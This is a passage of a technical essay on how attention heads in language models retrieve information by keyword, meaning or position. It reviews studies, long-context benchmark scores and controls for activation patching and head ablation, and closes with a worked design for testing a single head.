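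Models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its record, and on the reflexive one when it came first. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can hold information about Tim, so the model can use the name to find the drink. But the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so the position of "Tim" cannot hold information about the drink. To answer who loves tea, the model has to find "tea", get a pointer to Tim from there, and follow it.

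A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself. To separate them, the experimenters used donor prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the receiving prompt. Moving the state at the same layer as before no longer produced the donor's answer, presumably because the receiving prompt contained no "cod" for the pointer to refer to. Moving it one layer later did produce "cod", so by then the state contained the answer itself.

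They then wrote a formula for the score of each record i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the records that the position, the name and the pointer pick out. N is a bell curve centred on p with width σ, and each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The width and the weights on the name and the pointer all vary with the place in the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities. Position alone, without the bell curve, scored 0.44, worse than giving every record the same probability (0.50). Removing the name term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last in its record, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when it came first.

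When the experimenters put more filler between the records, up to 500 tokens at a time, the lexical mechanism in Gemma 2 2B weakened. Position became slightly more influential but less precise, especially for early records. The experimenters suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

The lexical mechanism fits keyword matching, but the same name appears in the records and the questions, as Alice does in the experiment by Kale and colleagues, so the model could be matching either the word or the person. Using "the physician" in the records and "the doctor" in the questions would distinguish the two. The swap also moved everything at the last token, so it can't identify which heads performed the lookup.

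### Letters in a multiple-choice question

Lieberum and colleagues had earlier found a similar mixture of identity and order in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model much larger than those most interpretability researchers were then studying. They examined how Chinchilla chooses among the answers A, B, C and D, and found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

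The letter comes before its answer, so these heads can't find the letter by looking for the answer's text at the letter's position. Other heads attend to the text of the right answer and bring information about it to the last token, where that information enters the query. The query could then represent either "B" or "the second option".

Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions, which worked as well as the full vectors on ordinary questions. To test whether these dimensions represented the order of the options or the letters A to D, they replaced the letters with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P. The dimensions should have worked as well as before if they represented only the order, and failed if they represented only the letters. With the random capitals, the three dimensions recovered a third to a half of the loss, which measures how well the model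 predicts the right letter.

So the heads seem to use both an option's place in the list, such as "second option", and something specific to the usual letters. Training may explain why the usual letters matter, since lists labelled A to D are far more common than lists labelled O, E, B and P. The heads probably don't rely on a fixed position in the text, because the experimenters swapped queries and keys between prompts of different lengths. Replacing the letters with numbers was uninformative, because Chinchilla could no longer do the task well even without any intervention.

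### Choosing between copies of a keyword

A keyword search returns every occurrence of a word, but a model often needs only one of them. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied what determines which occurrence a model uses. They repeated one token several times among random tokens, ended the prompt with the same token, and measured the probability the model gave to each token that had followed it earlier. They averaged the results over 5,000 random prompts per condition so that the meanings of particular words would not favour one position over another.

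All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed the repeated one, but they differed in which copies they favoured. Mistral-7B favoured later copies. Gemma 2 9B favoured copies in the middle when there were few and later ones when there were many. The probabilities were often low. Llama-3.1-8B gave each following token a probability of about 0.3% with three copies and less than 0.1% with 40. A single matching token in random text therefore only weakly prompts this model to copy.

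In their second experiment, Bajaj and colleagues added a token of context before each copy. If letters stand for tokens, a prompt might contain the triples BAH, CAF, XAM, GAD and RAP, with 200 random tokens between them, and end in "XA". The last token, A, matches all five triples equally well, but only XAM has an X before the A. The four transformers gave M the highest probability in most cases, so they used the earlier token to choose among the copies. H, F, D and P also became somewhat more likely, as partial matching would predict.

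A triple's position in the prompt still affected retrieval in this experiment. The paper's abstract reports that retrieval was weakest for triples in the middle, but its results describe generally better retrieval for later triples than for earlier ones. Either way, if a keyword test moves the matching word, a preference for recent text could look like a difference in matching.

Disabling the heads with the highest induction scores usually weakened the copying. In 13 of 16 comparisons across the four transformers, it lowered the average probability of the following tokens more than disabling the same number of random heads did. The largest difference was about 0.0002, in Llama with 100 heads disabled, where the starting probability was only around 0.001.

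Two of the other models, Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, have no attention heads. They carry information forward in a fixed-size state, yet they also favoured the tokens that had followed earlier copies. A model's preference for repeated words therefore doesn't by itself show that attention heads match keywords.

### Scores when the question and text share no words

The same limitation applies to NoLiMa, which scores whole models. The original tests in *NoLiMa* covered 12 models. With 32,000 tokens of text, ten of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. The project later added newer models, and its results as of July 2025 include:

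| Model | Short texts (up to 1,000 tokens) | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 89.2 | 69.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 72.1 | 42.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4 | 64.7 | 41.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 | 31.9 | 14.2 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6 | 32.7 | 9.5 | – |

Models that reason before answering did better, but their scores also fell as texts got longer. On the ten hardest pairs of question and needle, OpenAI's o3 fell from 100% on short texts to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%. These models are well over a year old, so their scores are poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Small open models still did worse on longer texts in November 2026. According to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context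 LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6 at 4,000 tokens and 4.0 at 32,000.

*NoLiMa* attributes the decline to attention, which has more trouble finding the relevant passage in a long text when there is no literal match. The high scores on short texts support this. They show that the models can usually connect Dresden with the Semper Opera House, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the failures in long texts. Many models also handle far longer texts on ordinary needle tests, where the question and needle share words.

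But a decline doesn't require heads that match only words. Suppose a head gives a needle a score of 12 if it repeats the question's word and 8 if it is only related in meaning, and gives every other token a score of 0. Its attention to the needle would be:

| Length of text | Same word | Related meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 99% | 75% |
| 32,000 tokens | 84% | 9% |

This head responds strongly to meaning, but in a long text it gives the needle almost no attention when the shared word is missing. The many irrelevant tokens together take most of the attention, which reduces the needle's share far more when the match is weaker. NoLiMa's results are therefore good evidence that shared words help, but they don't show that heads ignore meaning.

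Position also affects retrieval. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* tested a method that adjusts the rotary position encoding based on the question. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7 to 56.5 at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 at 32,000. The question and needle shared no more words than before, so a model can improve considerably without a literal match.

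A model that reasons in writing can create the missing match. Asked about Dresden, it can write down "Semper Opera House" and then look for those words. On the hardest pairs, instructions to reason step by step raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 55.5 to 73.0 at 4,000 tokens, but only from 8.9 to 10.1 at 32,000. Either the model rarely wrote the right words when given the longer texts, or finding them was no longer its main problem.

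A model may also find the needle but not write the answer. The heads that LOCOS selects matter for writing the answer, and the heads that Ma and colleagues chose for HeadMem often find NoLiMa's needles. We can't tell from overall accuracy which of these heads failed.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) separates some of these failures by requiring models to cite the needle as well as answer the question. If a model cites the right needle but gives the wrong answer, it probably found the passage and failed afterwards. The test also includes texts with a second needle that states the missing fact, either truthfully or falsely. If a false version placed the opera house in another city, the model's answer would show whether it relied on the text or on its stored knowledge.

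To find the heads responsible, we would need to ask two questions about the same needle, "Who has been to Dresden?" and "Who lives next to the Semper Opera House?" The text, the needle's position and the answer stay the same, but only the second question repeats the needle's words. A head that attends to the needle for the second question but not the first is a good candidate for keyword matching, and disabling it should hurt the second answer more than the first.

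## Controls that catch a misleading result

A head that passes the test with the two questions about Yuki looks like a keyword matcher, but some of the effect of disabling it could come from the intervention itself rather than from losing what the head normally does.

### Combining vectors from two prompts

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a circle to show how a swap can create an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and two of them are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking one coordinate from each can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41. They also found that three common methods for intervening on real networks produce unnatural states. Some of these states do no harm, because later layers ignore them. Others activate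 connections that the model doesn't use on ordinary text and can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

To test whether they could detect such connections, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four models. The connections stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between the altered vector and natural ones predicted this dependence poorly. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two distance measures did worse than chance in every model. A better test was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges for the same answer and measure how much of the answer's lead disappeared.

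In the unmodified models, this check flagged none of the successful swaps of a whole residual-stream vector. That is reassuring, but the check can miss misleading successes. It caught at most 2.6% of them when Liu and Chen planted connections that kept every neuron within its normal range and made only their combination unusual. It also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last position, so it would miss a hidden route through attention.

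A simpler control for a key swap is to take the new key from a prompt with the same keyword but different wording. Suppose a head gives "Oslo" a score of 6 in a prompt containing "physician Oslo", and the score drops to 1 when we replace the key for "Oslo" with one from another prompt containing "plumber Oslo". Either the loss of "physician" or the unfamiliar context carried by the new key could explain the drop. If a key from a different prompt containing "physician Oslo" keeps the score near 6, the unfamiliar context didn't cause the drop. If that key also lowers the score to 1, we can't tell from the experiment whether the keyword matters.

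A control changed the conclusion in Quirke (2026), *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*. Quirke moved the output of an attention head in a Qwen model from prompts about adding times to prompts about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, which suggested that the head carried the instruction to add. But moving the head's output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the first increase is not evidence that the head carried that instruction.

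Donor prompts should also closely resemble the original. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the measured effect of a swap includes an interaction with the rest of the model, and that this interaction tends to grow with the difference between the swapped vectors. They ranked heads in two ways, by damaging each one in an intact run and by restoring each one in a damaged run. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. With less similar prompts, in a task about names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends replacing words with similar ones, because some other ways of corrupting a prompt seem to put models in unusual states.

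An experimenter who swaps only the part of a key that represents a word (a "keyword direction") should also report the effect of swapping the whole key, because a learned part of a vector can have a larger effect than the whole. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found a case in Qwen2.5-0.5B where swapping one learned direction moved the model's verdict on a film three times as far as swapping the complete vector. The rest of the vector had the opposite effect, and the training method had rewarded directions with large effects.

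### Other heads that take over

Disabling a head may leave an answer unchanged even if the model normally uses that head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer stops working, a later one appears to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They measured it as

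self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution to it

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the logit.

Some of this repair involves no other head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, which makes the divisor smaller and the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of the repair. Zeroing a head's output can change the divisor more than replacing it with the head's output on another text, so the choice of ablation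 can affect how important the head appears.

Backup heads are harder to find because they look unimportant when tested one at a time. In the task about names, GPT-2 small has heads that copy the right name and backup heads that take over only when the first group is disabled. Nam et al., in *Causal Head Gating*, also found that Llama 3 models contain several small sets of heads that are each enough to perform a task. If disabling a suspected keyword matcher changes nothing, the experimenter should check whether other heads now contribute more to the answer, and disable those too. Measuring the suspected head's attention and output directly also helps, because later layers cannot change them.

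### When attention weights hardly move

If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP\**. The weight on that position is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(c − s))

where s is its score and c is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. With c = 4, the weights are:

| Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| 12 | 99.97% |
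| 8 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 1.8% |
| −4 | 0.03% |

A key swap that lowers the score from 12 to 8 reduces the weight by less than two percentage points. Someone looking only at weights would conclude that the key hardly matters, even though the score fell by a third.

Fast methods that estimate the effect of a swap from the slope of this curve have the same problem, because the slope is close to zero at both ends. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys whose real effects were large but whose estimated effects were small. They correct for this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the slope only for the rest of the model.

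Reporting scores alongside weights exposes the problem. Adding competing records to the prompt can also help because it moves the head to the steep part of the curve. If the added records raise c from 4 to 10, the same fall in score from 12 to 8 reduces the weight from 88% to 12%.

Competition between words can hide a weaker match. Luger and colleagues note that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A higher scores. Suppose "physician" scores 6 and "doctor" scores 3. When both are present, "physician" gets 95% of their combined attention weight, and the head looks like a keyword matcher. When only "doctor" is present, it may get most of the attention, and the head looks like a meaning matcher. A test should therefore include prompts with each word alone and with both together.

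Accuracy can hide changes too. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on copying four-word sequences, where it scored 99.5%, and on sums, where it scored zero. Removing a head could not lower the score on sums, and on copying it could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the right answer still shows changes in both cases.

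### Changing one head and nothing else

In a model with grouped-query attention, several heads share each key, so replacing a key never tests a single head. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, which means seven heads share each key. One of the seven might match words, another meanings, and a third positions, and a key swap would measure a mixture of all three.

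Testing one head at a time can instead understate an effect, because other heads in its group may do similar work. In Mistral-7B, four query heads share each key. *A Implies B* (2024) reports a strong effect from patching all four heads in one group together, but only "somewhat positive" scores from patching two of them individually.

Heads that share a key still have their own queries and outputs, which an experimenter can change separately. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) scales down one head's output before the model combines it with the others. To test a key in a single head, the experimenter can compute that head's scores with the donor key while the other heads keep using the original.

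Coding errors can also change the wrong component. Huang found an existing program that was supposed to disable one GPT-2 head but instead zeroed part of the attention layer's output after W_O had mixed all the heads. The effects it measured had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and none of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the correct top five. Researchers could catch many such errors by checking that disabling one head leaves the outputs of the other heads in its layer unchanged, and that replacing a vector with itself has no effect.

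### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Damaging a component shows whether an answer needs it, and restoring it in a damaged run shows whether it is enough to bring the answer back. The two tests can disagree, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows with two simple arrangements of components A and B:

| Arrangement | Damage A in an intact run | Restore A in a damaged run |
|---|---|---|
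| The answer needs both A and B | Answer lost | No effect |
| Either A or B is enough | No effect | Answer restored |

In keyword matching, a high score needs both a suitable query and a suitable key, but when two heads find the same passage, either one can be enough. Testing in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters. For example, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) explains how an automatic search that only restores components can overlook one of two parts that the answer needs.

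Disabling a head may make the model worse at everything, so its effect on copying has to be compared with its effect on another task. Huang selected five heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Disabling them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. But disabling them also affected sums. When Huang subtracted that effect, the five heads no longer differed clearly from random ones (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat gave even weaker evidence (p = 0.274). Three of the five are in the first layer, where induction heads cannot exist, so a head can have a large, repeatable effect on copying without being the head that finds the text to copy.

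The five heads Quirke selected for time arithmetic passed several tests before failing the transfer test. Disabling them hurt time arithmetic much more than other tasks. A simple classifier could read information about the task from their outputs, and restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results didn't show that the leading head carried a reusable instruction to add. The failed transfer doesn't rule one out either, because Quirke had no known case in these models where such a transfer between heads should succeed.

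The two questions about Yuki test whether a head's effect is specific to keyword matching. If disabling the head hurts both answers equally, it may match meanings, or it may only help write an answer that another head has retrieved.

### Opposite effects in a small and a large model

Even a well-controlled result may hold for only one model. In *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* (Transactions on Machine Learning Research), Tran studied heads that join the parts of terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text". Disabling such heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters but raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion.

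Tran concludes that the larger model no longer needs these heads. If so, they would resemble the heads that *Causal Head Gating* (2025) classifies as "interfering" rather than "facilitating" or "irrelevant". But performance could also improve after ablation because the rest of the model overcompensates for the missing head, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model had no use for it.

The two figures, 16.7% and 33.3%, probably rest on very few answers. The code page for an earlier version, *Attention-Head Binding as a Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* (2026), gives the same results and lists a pilot set of 12 prompts about three terms. On 12 prompts, the changes would be two and four answers. The later paper also has a set of 205 prompts, but no whole number of answers out of 205 rounds to either percentage.

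The results also may not generalise across models, and size is not the only reason. Ablation had negligible effects in OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different random starting points, four depended on the heads, while the fifth performed worse because of them.

Architecture may also matter. On repeated random tokens, Venkatesh had to disable 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B to cause 80% of the possible damage, but only six each in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, but the two model families also differ in training. The counts may not be comparable either, because removing a shared key or value in Qwen affects every head that uses it.

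### A complete test of one head

The following test shows whether a head selects a record by its word or by its meaning. Each prompt lists eight records, each an occupation and a city, and ends with one of the occupations, as in "physician Oslo lawyer Rome … physician". The experimenter first finds a head that attends from the last word to the correct city, using occupations that won't appear in the test. The test itself uses pairs of single-token synonyms, and each synonym in a pair is the last word equally often. The correct record appears equally often in each of the eight positions.

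The main intervention replaces the key at "Oslo", for this head only. The query, the values and the other heads' scores stay the same. Each donor key comes from the same position in a prompt of the same length. The experimenter records these predictions before running the test:

| Source of the donor key | Head matches words | Head matches meanings | Head reads by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | No change | No change | No change |
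| "physician Oslo" among different records | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| "doctor Oslo" | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| "plumber Oslo" | Score falls | Score falls | Little change |

R is the ratio used earlier to place a synonym between an unrelated word and an exact match. All three of its scores now come from runs with a donor key, so the swap disturbs each of them. Suppose the original score is 6.0 and the donor keys give 5.6 for the same word, 2.1 for the synonym and 1.4 for the unrelated word. R is then (2.1 − 1.4)/(5.6 − 1.4), or about 0.17. The same-word key scores 4.2 points above the unrelated word, compared with 4.6 for the original key, so the swap itself did little damage.

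The experimenter also sets the cut-offs in advance. One reasonable choice is to count R as evidence of word matching if its whole 95% confidence interval is below 0.25, and as evidence of meaning matching if the whole interval is above 0.75. The swap is valid only if the same-word key keeps at least 80% of the original gap. If the unrelated key barely lowers the score, the gap is too small to divide by, and the head is probably using position.

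A second intervention tests whether the answer depends on the match. The experimenter blocks this head's attention from the last word to the correct city, both in prompts that repeat the occupation and in prompts that use its synonym. For comparison, the experimenter also blocks other heads in the same layer. If blocking the original head doesn't change the answers, the experimenter looks for heads that compensate for the blocked one and blocks those too.

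To test whether the key is sufficient, the experimenter takes a prompt that contains "plumber Oslo" and ends in "physician", then replaces the head's key at "Oslo" with the one from "physician Oslo". If the key is sufficient, the head should now attend to "Oslo" and raise the logit for "Oslo".

The accuracy comparison determines the number of prompts. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% with separate groups of prompts, each condition needs about

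(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

prompts. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. Running the same prompts with and without the block usually takes fewer. If 12% of answers go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 110 prompts are enough.

Prompts built from the same synonym pair tend to give similar results, so the test needs a larger sample. With ten prompts per pair and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the sample has to be 1.9 times as large, or about 550 prompts per condition for separate groups. Adding synonym pairs is therefore better than writing more prompts with the same pairs. Showing that blocking hurts same-word prompts more than synonym prompts also takes about twice as many prompts per condition, because it compares two differences instead of one.

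The possible outcomes count as follows:

| Outcome | Verdict on keyword matching |
|---|---|
| R below 0.25, and blocking hurts same-word answers more than synonym answers | For, and the answers depend on it |
| R below 0.25, but blocking doesn't change the answers | For this head, but no evidence that the answers depend on it |
| R above 0.75 | Against: the head matches meanings |
| The unrelated key barely lowers the score | Against: the head probably reads by position |
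| R between the cut-offs, or an interval that crosses one | Neither: the head may do both, or the sample is too small |
| The same-word key also lowers the score sharply | Neither: the swap itself disturbed the head |

A low R rules out matching by synonym, but not by spelling or sound. The rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 might also have scored "physician" far above "doctor". An extra donor key from "physicist Oslo" would test for this, because "physicist" looks and sounds more like "physician" than "doctor" does but means something different. If that key keeps most of the score, the head is matching something looser than the exact word.
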